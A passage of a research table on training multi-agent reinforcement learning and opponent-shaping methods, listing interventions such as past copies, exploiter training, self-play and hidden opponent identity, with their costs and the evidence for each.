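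| Include past copies of the agent | Training settles on one way of playing, or retaliation fades because nobody defects | Storing old versions and spending games on them; old copies share the agent's blind spots | Mixed: Piche and colleagues needed them in one bargaining game but not the other, and Best Response Shaping did nearly as well without them |
| Train against exploiters | A policy looks safe against fixed defectors but has a weakness that a learner can find | A new opponent to train each time, plus further training for the agent, which took six rounds of 200 steps for DUOS; without self-play it can teach extortion | Mixed: Lee and colleagues found a clear benefit in matching pennies but not in the prisoner's dilemma; Best Response Shaping did well, though against an exploiter like its training partner |
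| Reserve a share of training for self-play or for other shapers | The agent exploits weaker partners but fails with its own kind | Private conventions that work only with training partners, so separate runs have to be paired to detect them | Good for cooperation with the agent's own kind, from COALA-PG, M-FOS and Best Response Shaping; weak for strangers, and self-play alone often ends in defection |
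| Hide the opponent's identity | The agent learns a separate policy for other learners and defects against them | The agent has to spend early rounds identifying its opponent, and a wrong opening can be costly | Moderate: Weis and colleagues found the effect with two algorithms, but in one game and with full information about the fixed opponents |
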